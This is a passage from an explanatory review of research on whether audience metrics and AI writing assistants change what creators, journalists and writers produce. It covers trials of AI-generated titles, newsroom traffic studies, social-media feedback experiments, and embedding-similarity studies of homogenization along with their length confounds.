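Spotter's case studies have the same weaknesses. *Mitch Boyer Triples Views and Boosts RPM 53%* compares a cyclist's videos from the four months before he adopted the tool with those from the four months after. *Top Fives Sees 149% Increase in Views with Optimized Ideation Workflow* reports the 149% increase for "select videos" without explaining who selected them or how. Both are within-creator comparisons, so comparing within one creator is not enough to avoid these weaknesses.

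The headline number also varies. A version of Spotter's *Ready to find your next hit?* on the company's partner site gives an increase of 11% instead of 49%, and 194 million total views instead of 844 million, with no explanation. Spotter closed the tool to the public in October 2025, citing the large platforms' move into the same business, according to Tubefilter's *Spotter shuts off public access to its gen AI suite Studio* (2025). The closure isn't evidence that the advice failed, and there was never enough public information to tell whether it worked.

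### What a convincing test would look like

A figure like Spotter's would be more believable if the company gave the tool to a random half of the creators who asked for it, then counted every video from both halves, including those from creators who had access but never used it. Meta's AdLlama trial randomized advertisers this way, though both groups had an AI tool.

*The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial on a large Asian short-video platform. In August 2023, the platform offered AI-written titles to about half of two million video makers and none to the rest. Access raised valid watches (roughly, views of at least seven seconds) by 1.6%. For videos that used the AI title unchanged, the estimated gain was 7.1%.

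Most of the benefit came from videos that would otherwise have had no title. The share of videos with a title rose from 59% to 83%, which helped the platform's recommendation system match videos to viewers. For videos whose creators would have written a title anyway, Zhang and colleagues estimate that using the AI's title reduced valid watches by 38%, so the average gain would have been misleading for a creator who already wrote titles. Titles that creators had heavily rewritten did best, but creators chose which ones to rewrite, so this may partly reflect the effort they put into those videos.

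An advantage that some creators gain in a trial, even one this large, may shrink once everyone has the tool, because creators compete for the same viewers. A finding can also go out of date. For example, features of petition text stopped predicting success on one site after it gave everyone an AI writer.

An ad can win an A/B test partly because of who saw it, so it may not win for someone with a different audience. When an advertiser tests two ads on Meta's platforms, Meta randomly divides users into two groups, but its delivery system then chooses who in each group sees the ad. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 such tests and found that 22% of the measured differences between the two audiences were large enough to matter by a common standard. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with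 no ad, almost none of the differences were that large. Several of the researchers work at Meta, and they point out that the uneven delivery is deliberate, because advertisers want to know how each ad will do with the audience it will actually get.

A creator could run a trial by tossing a coin before each video to decide whether to use the advisor, but views vary so much that the trial would need many videos. Suppose a channel's good videos typically get a little over twice as many views as its ordinary ones (a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm of views). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 49%, the creator would need more than 60 videos with the advisor and as many without, which is over two years of weekly uploads. Detecting a gain of 10% would take about 1,100 of each. Most creators will therefore need to rely partly on other people's results, and within-creator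 estimates from accounts like their own are a better guide than a pooled average.

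## Do audience numbers change what people make?

Newsrooms are a good place to see whether people act on audience data, because journalists had detailed audience figures for years before AI advisors appeared. Such figures could affect how much people produce, which subjects they choose, how they write and how similar their work becomes. Large randomized experiments have measured the effect on quantity, but the evidence about subjects and similarity comes almost entirely from interviews.

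### Ranking headlines with and without traffic data

Many newsrooms use Chartbeat, a service that shows how many people are reading each story at that moment. In *Beaten by Chartbeat?*, Lamot and Van Aelst (2019) tested whether its figures sway journalists' judgment. They asked 136 political journalists in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to imagine running their outlet's website and to rank five invented headlines by how prominently they would display them.

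Four headlines were the same for everyone. The fifth was either hard news, about how many young unemployed people find a job within six months, or soft news, about whether a popular television show would return. Each story had a good-news and a bad-news version. Of the journalists, 55 saw a copy of the Chartbeat display with the fifth headline's traffic rising, 54 saw it falling, and 27 saw no traffic figures. The table gives the fifth headline's average position, where 5 is the most prominent and 1 the least.

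| Traffic shown | Hard and soft news together | Soft news only |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 3.00 | 2.52 |
| None | 2.67 | 1.64 |
| Falling | 2.46 | 1.38 |

Journalists placed the headline about half a position higher when its traffic was rising than when it was falling. The gap was more than a full position for soft news, but traffic made almost no difference for hard news. This contrast is less certain than the overall effect because it was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance once Lamot and Van Aelst also controlled for the journalists' experience and their usual exposure to audience data. Probably only about 13 journalists ranked the soft headline without traffic figures.

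Whether a headline was hard or soft affected its ranking far more than its traffic did. It accounted for about 33% of the variation in rankings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 6% for traffic. Traffic and negative news had nearly the same estimated effect (6.3% and 6.7%), although the paper describes the effect of traffic as limited by comparison. Veteran journalists responded to the traffic figures about as much as newer ones did.

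The journalists, acting as editors in an imaginary newsroom, placed finished headlines rather than choosing what to write. An outlet that promotes soft stories when their traffic rises may later commission more of them, but a ranking exercise can't show this.

### Two newsrooms with the same dashboard

*The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) is the best early source on daily work with audience numbers. It draws on fieldwork at Chartbeat and two of its clients, the blog network Gawker Media and The New York Times. Gawker displayed its most-read stories on a large screen, ranked its writers publicly by traffic and paid bonuses based on how many visitors each site attracted. The Times withheld traffic data from most of its reporters. Its editors worried that reporters would chase frivolous subjects, or misread the figures and use them to dispute editors' decisions.

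Gawker writers returned to subjects that had done well, such as angry letters and friendships between animals of different species. After a short post about the end of a television series drew surprisingly many readers, the head of one site ordered another for the morning after the finale and didn't mind what it said. Writers also posted very often because they couldn't predict which posts would succeed. One compared this to buying more lottery tickets and admitted that it left less time for long, reported features.

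Gawker also provides an example of Goodhart's law. Management wanted writers to have real conversations with readers, so it told them to join the comments under at least 80% of their posts. Some writers told Petre they could easily meet this target with replies like "great point!"

The two companies used the same tool with very different results, which suggests that rankings and bonuses matter more than access to the data. But the companies also differed in history, ownership and the people they attracted. Nearly everyone Petre asked at Gawker said people had to be competitive to do well there.

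### What headline tests taught writers

By 2018, many newsrooms were using A/B tests to choose headlines. *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2019) is based on interviews with nine people from media organizations and one from a company that sold testing tools. A test usually compared two to five headlines, and in some newsrooms the winner replaced the others automatically.

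Besides choosing headlines, staff used the test results to form general rules for writing them, such as including numbers and quotations or starting an explanatory headline with "how" or "why". Some newsrooms tested less once they had settled on these rules. One interviewee used test results to train junior writers to find a stronger angle before they began a story, so the headline data was starting to influence the articles as well.

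Test results also gave audience staff more influence over editors. One staff member described telling a colleague that a story about puppies and babies should have a photo of a puppy, because the data showed more people clicked on puppies. Presenting the data as neutral evidence made the disagreement less personal. Editors could still reject a headline they thought inaccurate. Most interviewees saw clickbait as a thing of the past, but one said some reporters wrote clickbait headlines to win tests, because a win brought their stories more views on the site.

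### Stories that journalists defended and stories they let go

For *Clickbait Crime News?*, Ben-Menachem (2026) interviewed 58 crime journalists in 40 US newsrooms between 2022 and 2024. Crime stories reliably attract readers, so most of these reporters could meet their audience targets without changing anything. Many still refused to accept audience numbers as a measure of good work.

Ben-Menachem went back through the interviews and counted four ways of dealing with metrics. In 24 interviews, interviewees described ignoring metrics; in 21, overruling them; in 18, making them part of how they worked; and in 12, citing them only when it helped their case. About half of the reporters did more than one of these, and those who had embraced metrics often overruled them too.

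Coverage of jails was the clearest case of journalists overruling audience numbers. Several kept reporting on conditions inside jails even though they believed few people would read the stories. One was an editor who could run stories that did badly because his desk had the best numbers in the newsroom. Elsewhere, reporters who wanted to cover prisons could not persuade their editors, even with favorable audience data. But one reporter said her editors became more open to stories critical of the justice system after such stories drew large audiences.

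Newsrooms cut other kinds of coverage with little argument, using audience data to justify dropping routine reports of car crashes, robberies and nonfatal shootings, and incremental updates on court cases. One newsroom eliminated its court reporter's post after finding that the start of a trial drew 900 to 1,000 views, while a daily update often drew only 200. Some reporters were angry about the cuts, including one who thought any sudden death on the road was news. Others were relieved because they had never thought the coverage was worth their time.

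Much of this lost coverage was hard news, which seems to conflict with Lamot and Van Aelst's finding that traffic had little effect on hard news. But their hard-news headline was about unemployment, a subject that few political journalists would consider minor. Audience numbers may most influence stories that journalists don't feel strongly about, whether those are soft news or the fourth day of a trial.

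Interviews with reporters probably understate the influence of metrics, because editors often hide it. One editor in the study had traffic goals for her reporters but knew that asking someone for 200,000 clicks a month would go badly, so she looked for assignments that would get clicks and that reporters would also want to do. A reporter who claims to ignore metrics may be working on a story that an editor chose for its likely traffic.

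### Why subscriptions were easier to accept than page views

Between about 2015 and 2020, many US news organizations moved from counting page views to counting how many readers subscribed because of a story. Crime reporters did well on both measures but disliked the page-view measure much more.

Part of the reason was how employers had used page views. One court reporter said his newspaper laid off a quarter of its newsroom to make room for audience engagement staff, then tied raises and bonuses to targets that included three stories a day. After a video of a dancing police officer went viral in 2014, the same newsroom had to find another dancing officer every year. Another reporter said an editor at her previous newspaper had pushed for awful headlines that "took the humanity out of what was going on for the clicks".

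Page views also seemed to depend on luck. A story could do well because someone posted it on Reddit or Google featured it, which had little to do with the reporting. Reporters who understood the data best were often the most convinced that they couldn't control their numbers.

Reporters saw subscriptions as a better proxy for their own goal, because subscriptions appeared to reward work they already respected. Editors believed that people pay for investigations and for stories they can't find elsewhere, and those who had checked their data said it supported this. One said that routine police reports brought in few subscribers, while a profile of a victim brought in many more.

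Ben-Menachem points out that the new metric is more of a threat to reporters' independence because it usually matches their own judgment. Reporters can dismiss page views as crude, but the new metric is harder to object to. It does not always match their judgment, though. Daily crime reports attracted few subscribers, so the metric gave newsrooms another reason to drop them, and some newsrooms kept page views as a second target.

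The study covers a single beat with an unusually large audience. Three-quarters of the journalists contacted did not take part, and those who did described their own past behavior. Nobody analyzed the articles to see how coverage had changed.

### Dramas that change with the numbers

Feedback can work much faster in fiction. A micro-drama is a serial made for phones, with episodes of one to three minutes. Viewers often reach a point where they must pay to find out what happens. In China, a team can make one of these serials in less than a month. For *Audience in the Loop*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people, most of them writers, directors and others who make micro-dramas for Chinese or overseas platforms.

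Two of the main measures are the completion rate (the share of viewers who watch to the end) and the paid conversion rate (the share who pay to continue). A screenwriter told Cao and colleagues that conversion rates and likely revenue came first in creative decisions. A chief editor said platform metrics and viewers' comments determined whether a series continued, changed course or expanded.

Audience numbers can influence a series before it is made. Writers study charts of popular themes, such as rebirth combined with revenge, and some teams release short clips to test a costume or a pairing of characters. When a new episode gets few views, a team may buy traffic and watch the data for about half an hour to see whether the platform's algorithm starts recommending the episode.

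In one series, viewers kept commenting that the second male lead was more handsome than the first. The writers gave him more scenes and close-ups, and by the fourth episode likes had risen 115%, comments 70% and shares 263%. This shows that comments changed the script but, like Spotter's before-and-after comparisons, it is weak evidence that the extra screen time caused the rise.

Such quick changes are not yet standard. Most companies film episodes in batches, so data from one series mainly affects the next. Even this delayed feedback may change what people who make micro-dramas produce. Several described falling into formulas, and one screenwriter left his company partly because the work gave him so little room for his own voice. The short format also encourages formulas, since viewers must recognize a character within seconds, so it is impossible to tell from the interviews how much the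 metrics contributed.

Some creators also doubted that the feedback was real. Paid promotion can inflate view counts, and one director had stopped reading comments because he could no longer tell which ones were AI-generated. A team that rewrites a character in response to such comments may not be responding to real viewers.

### Experiments that give people more feedback

Social media platforms can test this more cleanly than newsrooms because they can randomly choose whose posts to show more widely, then measure what those people do next. In these experiments, feedback consistently made people post more, but the size of the effect varied enormously.

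*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) reports an experiment with an effect at the low end of the range. Facebook randomly chose 2% of professional creators and showed their posts to more of their followers. These creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a similar group, but increased their posting by only 0.19%.

In the largest experiment, described in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) used data on 4.9 million Twitter users, some of whom had their posts boosted for two weeks. They estimate that each extra like, retweet or reply led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1% of users, the figure was more than two minutes, about 19 times the median. Extra engagement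 also led people to write more tweets. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers, but to use Twitter less regularly.

LinkedIn tried to use this kind of effect by adjusting its feed to direct more feedback to people who were likely to receive little. The number of creators who posted again rose by 5.26%, according to *Feedback Shaping* (Tu, Lo and colleagues, 2019). A version that predicted how much each person's posting would respond to feedback raised the number by a further 3.5%, but that gain could have been chance.

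The biggest estimates come from *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023), which studied two billion Reddit posts and a sample from TikTok. The paper found that three added comments led Reddit users to write 15% more posts, as quoted in Munger's *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*. People who went viral posted 183% more a day for the next month. The second figure needs more caution because no experimenter decides who goes viral, so the estimate depends on finding cases where the attention was close to accidental.

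These results may be less inconsistent than they look. Tu and colleagues found that feedback was associated with smaller and smaller increases in posting as people received more of it. Three comments may be a lot for an ordinary Reddit user, while a professional on Facebook already gets plenty of likes and has other reasons to post.

None of the platform experiments shows whether feedback changes what people post about. The Facebook and Twitter experiments were poorly suited to finding out because they boosted all of a person's posts. Someone whose posts all get more likes learns that people are paying attention, but not which kind of post they prefer. A better test would randomly boost a creator's posts on one subject, then measure whether the creator returned to that subject more often.

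The researchers would also need a way to measure change in the posts. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a study of Reddit users, provides one. It pairs posts that received positive feedback with similar posts that did not, then compares each post with what its author wrote later. The comparison uses embedding similarity, a score of how alike two texts are based on a model's numerical representations of them. This method could show whether feedback leads people to repeat themselves, but not whether different people's posts are becoming more alike, because it compares each person's posts only with their own earlier ones.

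### Paying writers for attention

The best experimental evidence on how people write comes from varying their incentives instead of their feedback. Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, hired 149 freelance writers to summarize scientific findings about cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Each summary had a headline and about three sentences. On top of a fee that was usually $20, writers could earn a $5 bonus, and the conditions for the bonus differed at random:

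- One group earned it if a reader answered questions about the research correctly.
- Another earned it if a reader chose to read more about the research.
- A third earned it if a reader thought the summary would be among the most widely shared.

The two groups paid for attention included a smaller amount of accurate information about the research than the group paid to inform, though they made no more false statements. They gave more space to introducing the subject and less to how the researchers had studied it. They also added material of their own, often to show why the research mattered to readers. Their summaries were shorter and easier to read, with more than twice as many exclamation and question marks. These changes raised the share of readers who clicked to learn more from 20% when writers were paid to inform to 25% when they were paid for clicks.

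The writers saw no data on how any summaries had performed, so they relied on their own beliefs about what attracts readers. A goal can therefore change how people write even before any data arrives. Each group's instructions also described its goal, so the bonus may not have been necessary to produce the effect. Serra-Garcia then gave similar goals to GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI, and its 360 summaries showed broadly the same pattern. An AI advisor told to increase clicks may therefore push a text in much the same direction as a writer with a bonus would.

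### Do shared numbers make work more alike?

People's average style can change without their work converging. If every writer in Serra-Garcia's experiment had added two question marks, the summaries could still have differed from one another as much as before. To detect convergence, researchers need to compare people's work directly and see whether the differences shrink.

The evidence that shared audience metrics make people's work more alike comes only from interviews. Micro-drama creators say that competitors quickly copy a successful formula. Hagar and Diakopoulos found that different newsrooms' headline rules never contradicted one another, which would be expected if the newsrooms were all learning from clicks. But newsrooms also read the same published guides to headline writing, which could have produced the same agreement. Hagar and Diakopoulos suggest measuring whether headlines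 from different outlets have become more alike over time, and comparing outlets that focus on traffic with those that emphasize other values.

Metrics can also lead people to make different things from their competitors. An investigative reporter told Ben-Menachem that her newspaper had largely given up daily crime stories because four local television stations covered them faster. Those stories brought the paper neither page views nor subscribers, since readers could get them elsewhere. Its reporters went to find the victims' families instead, and the resulting stories did better.

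## Do writing assistants make different people's work more alike?

The effect of a shared assistant is easier to test than that of a shared metric, because researchers can give an assistant to some people at random and compare everyone's work. Several teams have done this, mostly before 2025 and with language models now far out of date. They usually found that work was somewhat more alike among people who had an assistant than among people who didn't. None of these experiments used an assistant designed to raise clicks, views or any other audience metric.

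### Short stories with AI ideas

In the best-known experiment, 293 people in the UK each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults (Doshi and Hauser, 2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*). Each person got one of three topics at random: an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. Ninety-five worked unaided, 100 could ask for one story idea from GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and 98 could ask for up to five. GPT-4's only instruction was to summarize a story on the writer's topic in three sentences. Writers could read each summary but not copy and paste it.

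Nearly nine in ten of the writers with access asked for at least one idea. Doshi and Hauser then had 600 other people rate the stories before learning which writers had used AI. They rated stories from the one-idea group 5.4% more novel than unaided stories, and those from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel. Writers who had scored low on a short creativity test gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embedding similarity, which most of the later research uses as well.

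### How the similarity score works

A language model can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content near one another. The usual way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. The length of a list, |a|, is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

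Suppose a model represents each story with only two numbers, and three sea stories are A = (4, 3), B = (3, 4) and C = (0, 5). All three vectors have length 5, so the score for A and B is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The score is 0.80 for B and C and 0.60 for A and C, so the average is 0.79. If C's writer had used an AI idea and the story's numbers had been (3, 4), the same as B's, the average would have been 0.97. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, and a single number usually has no obvious meaning.

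Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average embedding of the other stories in its group and multiplied the result by 100. Compared with unaided stories, similarity was 0.87 points higher for writers who could get one AI idea and 0.72 points higher for those who could get five. Scores for unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these effects are larger than they sound. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also about 5% closer to those ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that the ideas made the stories more alike.

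Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better-rated story by asking for an idea, but the stories become more alike as more writers ask. The experiment may exaggerate the similarity, because all the ideas on a given topic came from the same prompt. People who write their own prompts would probably get more varied ideas.

### Essays, lists of ideas and two countries

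In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) compared two writing assistants, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also tuned on human feedback. They hired 38 experienced freelance writers to write short argumentative essays on questions such as what matters most in what students learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. Both assistants offered five possible continuations whenever the writer pressed a key. The writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

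To compare the arguments in the 300 essays, Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to its key points. They then measured how much the key points of different essays used the same words in the same order. The average score was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the rise with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant. Phrases also recurred more often in the InstructGPT essays, where the most common five-word phrase appeared 14 times, compared with seven times for the most common one in the essays written alone.

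The extra similarity came from the text that InstructGPT supplied. The writers' own sentences repeated common phrases no more than before, and the key points they contributed were equally varied with both assistants. InstructGPT's five suggestions also resembled one another more than GPT-3's did. Using feedback to train a model to produce text people prefer may therefore make its suggestions less varied, but this experiment can't settle that because OpenAI had also made other changes between the two models.

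*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) looked at lists of ideas instead of finished texts. The 36 participants came up with ideas using either ChatGPT or Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic prompts for stuck artists. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with one tool as with the other, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Someone looking only at their own list would have no reason to suspect this. The study compared ChatGPT with another creative aid, so it doesn't show how participants would have done without either tool.

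An assistant can also pull one group's writing toward another's style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave writing tasks about culture to 118 people from India and the United States. Participants who received AI suggestions wrote more alike than those who did not, according to eWeek's *AI Writing Assistants Guilty of 'Cultural Stereotyping and Language Homogenization'*, and the paper's title indicates that the shift was toward Western styles. The assistant's defaults already matched the American participants' culture, but Indian participants spent more time editing the suggestions to fit their own, so they saved less time overall.

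### When the score tracks length

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that embedding similarity can largely measure how long texts are rather than what they say. Their main example is Liu's earlier study of two Reddit forums where people ask conservatives and liberals questions. It had found that conservatives' comments became more alike, relative to their earlier trend, after December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, while liberals' comments changed much less.

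For example, suppose the list for each of the three sea stories gains a third number, 10, representing what all English texts have in common. A becomes (4, 3, 10), B becomes (3, 4, 10) and C becomes (0, 5, 10). The average similarity rises from 0.79 to 0.96, although the differences between the stories have not changed. In some models, longer texts lie closer to this common direction, so they look more alike whatever they are about.

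To measure the effect of length, Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 long comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With DeBERTa, the model used in the earlier study, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. The writers and subjects were the same at every length, yet the increase was eight times as large as the reported change among conservatives.

They then ran a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from either forum, either political side and any month from 2019 to 2025. This kept the pattern of lengths and removed everything else. The placebo data still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

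Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Their similarity scores also fell until 2022 and then leveled off. The earlier analysis had extended the downward trend past 2022, so the level scores after that year looked like a jump. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant with any of the three models they tried.

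Longer texts can also falsely appear more alike. After ChatGPT's release, answers grew from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux, two technical question-and-answer sites. Both sites appeared more uniform when measured with DeBERTa, but a placebo based only on length showed an even larger rise in uniformity.

The 81% figure applies to one comparison of Reddit comments over time and is not direct evidence about experiments with writing assistants. Studies that compare periods are the most vulnerable to this problem, because text length nearly always changes over the years. Liu and Shu rated 31 studies for this risk and put six of the 12 that compare periods at medium or higher, compared with four of the other 19. The vulnerable studies include one of a petition site that gave its users an AI writer, and *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), which scores each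 review by its similarity to the average review in its group. A high rating means only that text length could have produced the result.

News can also distort the score. In the Reddit data, comments in different discussions became more alike in the week of a major political event and the week after, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. People were talking about the same thing, which doesn't necessarily mean they were writing in the same way. Researchers who compare the periods before and after ChatGPT could easily mistake the effect of a busy election year for the influence of AI.

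Liu and Shu recommend several precautions:

- Compare texts only with others of similar length, then average the results.
- Run the length placebo and publish it beside the main result. It needs no new embeddings.
- Use models trained to judge whether sentences are similar, and try more than one. One such model was nearly unaffected by cutting the Reddit comments, but another was affected even more than DeBERTa.
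- Check separately how much of a change comes from shared subjects.

### Rechecking the short stories

Doshi and Hauser's experiment should be fairly safe from these problems, because they assigned writers at random and everyone wrote exactly eight sentences. Liu and Shu tested this by computing new embeddings for all 293 stories with three different models. The original effect of one AI idea was 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average story in the one-idea group scored higher than about 71% of the unaided stories. With the new embeddings, the effect was smaller but still present with every model, ranging from 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations.

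Length may explain part of the similarity. The stories by writers with AI ideas were 10–17% longer, and after adjusting for length, the effect measured with DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06). Length is less likely to explain Padmakumar and He's result. The essays written with GPT-3 were slightly longer than those written with InstructGPT, yet only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than unaided ones.

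A common correction made the story result worse. All texts' embeddings share a component that inflates the scores, so researchers often subtract the average embedding from each one, which is called centering, and then rescale what remains to length 1. When Liu and Shu did this to the stories, the effect reversed with all three models, and stories written with an AI idea appeared less alike than unaided ones by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

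The rescaling caused this, because it made the score depend only on each story's direction from the average, not its distance. Seen from a town square, a house ten meters to the north and another ten meters to the south lie in opposite directions, though they are only 20 meters apart. Two farms five kilometers to the east lie in almost the same direction, even if they are 200 meters apart. The AI-assisted stories were like the two houses. They were close to the average, partly because two-thirds of the stories in the data came from the groups with AI access, and rescaling turned their small differences into large ones. When Liu and Shu measured each story's distance from its own group's average without rescaling, the original effect returned, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

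### Wording and approach

Even an accurate score may not show what has become more alike. Two recipes can share their phrasing and produce different dishes, or describe the same dish in different words. This distinction is easier to study in computer code, because a program's names and commands are fairly easy to separate from its method. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026.

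Burtch measured similarity in two ways. The first counts the words and word pairs in each program, giving more weight to uncommon ones, so it mainly picks up wording. The second uses embeddings from a model trained to find code that does similar things. In a check with artificial programs, the word counts grouped programs that used the same variable names, while the embeddings grouped programs that used the same method.

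After ChatGPT's release, programs in the same contest gradually became more alike in wording, but their similarity in method did not change significantly. They converged most in routine parts such as variable names, loading data and drawing charts. Calls to machine-learning algorithms, the choice that matters most in a contest, did not converge. The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so newcomers don't explain it.

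One example is the choice of random seed, a number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. Almost any number will do, but many programmers already used 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% at ChatGPT's release to 91.9% in May 2026.

Burtch attributes the similarity to people specifying what they care about and leaving the rest to the assistant. A contestant who tells it which algorithm to use but not what to call the variables gets the same names as everyone else. By this reasoning, a video maker who asks only for a punchier title would lose less of what makes their video different than one who asks for an idea, an outline and a hook.

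The finding that methods stayed diverse is less firm than the finding that wording converged. One of Burtch's measures centers and rescales the embeddings, the step that reversed the story result, but a second measure, which counts how many independent directions the programs vary in and does no rescaling, gave the same pattern. However, contests where more of the code looked AI-written had slightly more similar methods on one of the two measures.

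All the contestants in a Kaggle contest share a metric, the contest score, and their methods still stayed varied after assistants arrived, perhaps because copying the crowd rarely wins. But contestants were already trying to raise their scores before ChatGPT, so the study can't show how the score itself affects their work. Burtch also found that in contests where the programs were more alike, scores fell more between the public ranking and the final one, which uses hidden data. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people with similar programs may make the same mistakes.

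### Academic papers and online chat

The evidence from published writing is less consistent than the evidence from code. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. By one measure, the vocabulary within each paper was 18.9% more varied in 2024–2026 than in the three years before. This doesn't show that the papers differed more from one another, because many authors could have added the same new words.

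A more direct test is how often different papers share phrases. For each year, Kosch and colleagues took random sets of 25 papers and counted the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. AI is a poor explanation for this small rise, which began three conferences before the first one where authors could have used the new writing tools and ended when those tools were presumably most common.

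An earlier version of the phrase count showed a false decline because it included the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared more often in some years' files than in others. The conference also grew rapidly, attracted new authors and replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and the effects of these changes are hard to separate from those of AI.

The word "delve", one of the most recognizable signs of AI writing, became about nine times as common in CHI papers between 2022 and 2024, then returned to its old level by 2026. "Underscore" was still becoming more common in 2026. Authors may have dropped the words that readers had learned to associate with AI and kept those that attracted less attention.

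Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, found a similar rise and fall in messages on the chat platform Discord and in computer science papers. They measured how much easier each text was for a recent language model to predict than for one trained only on writing from before 2022. By this measure, writing moved toward the newer style in early 2023 and partly back by 2024. Of 2,100 Discord users, 18% moved clearly toward the AI-era style, 21% kept to more complex language that neither model predicted easily, and 41% changed their style only moderately while writing more about AI. Topics converged more than styles did, but mostly because people had started talking about AI, which they would have done without an assistant.

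### The structure of student essays

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, tested whether AI makes essays more alike in structure. They took 1,375 existing student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite each one three times, with a different instruction each time. The first instruction was only to improve the essay, the second asked for a stronger argument, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and the third let the model rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5, a larger model, then scored every version from 1 to 5 on five features.

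The table shows how much the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, changed from the original essays. A negative number means the scores moved closer together.

| Feature | "Improve" | Specific instructions | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections between and within paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
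| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Scores for connections between ideas converged most. When told to improve the essay, the model raised the average score of the weakest third on this feature from 2.09 to 4.07, and that of the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. This brought nearly every essay to about the same level. Scores for depth of argument moved closer together when the request was vague but spread out when it was specific.

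No student used AI in this study. Real students would have rejected some of the changes and made their own. The scores are also an indirect measure of similarity. If GPT-5 gives a 4 to almost every well-connected essay, the spread of scores will shrink even if the essays connect their paragraphs in different ways. Similarly, a wider spread in the scores for range of viewpoints means that some essays covered many more viewpoints than others, not that the class as a whole expressed more of them.

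### Which kinds of convergence are well supported?

There is good evidence that people's wording becomes more alike when they leave it to an assistant. Padmakumar and He found this in a controlled experiment, and Burtch found it in years of contest entries. The CHI papers suggest that the effect may not last in published prose, where people can notice an overused phrase and drop it.

There is also good evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike, though the effect is small. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a statistically significant increase in similarity of meaning, which publication bias did not explain. The increase was larger when the task confined people to a narrow range of subjects. Writing a title for a finished video is narrower in this sense than choosing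 the subject of the next one. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes preliminary evidence that people's work stays more alike on later tasks, after they stop using the tool.

These results may be compatible with Burtch's finding that methods did not converge. In the story and idea experiments, people asked the assistant for the idea itself. Kaggle contestants often know which method they want to try, and they have a strong reason to do something their rivals have not.

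The evidence that writing assistants make the structure of people's work more alike is suggestive at best, because in the most detailed study one AI rewrote essays and another scored them. The evidence on cultural style comes from a single experiment, which found an effect in a clear direction but included only 118 people from two countries and needs repeating with newer models. Switching to another company's assistant might not help much, since Neuroscience News reports that models from different companies also tend to give similar answers.

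### Does the advisor's objective matter?

An advisor built to raise watch time could make people's work more or less alike than these general-purpose assistants did. None of the studies randomly varied the audience metric an advisor was meant to raise and then compared different people's work.

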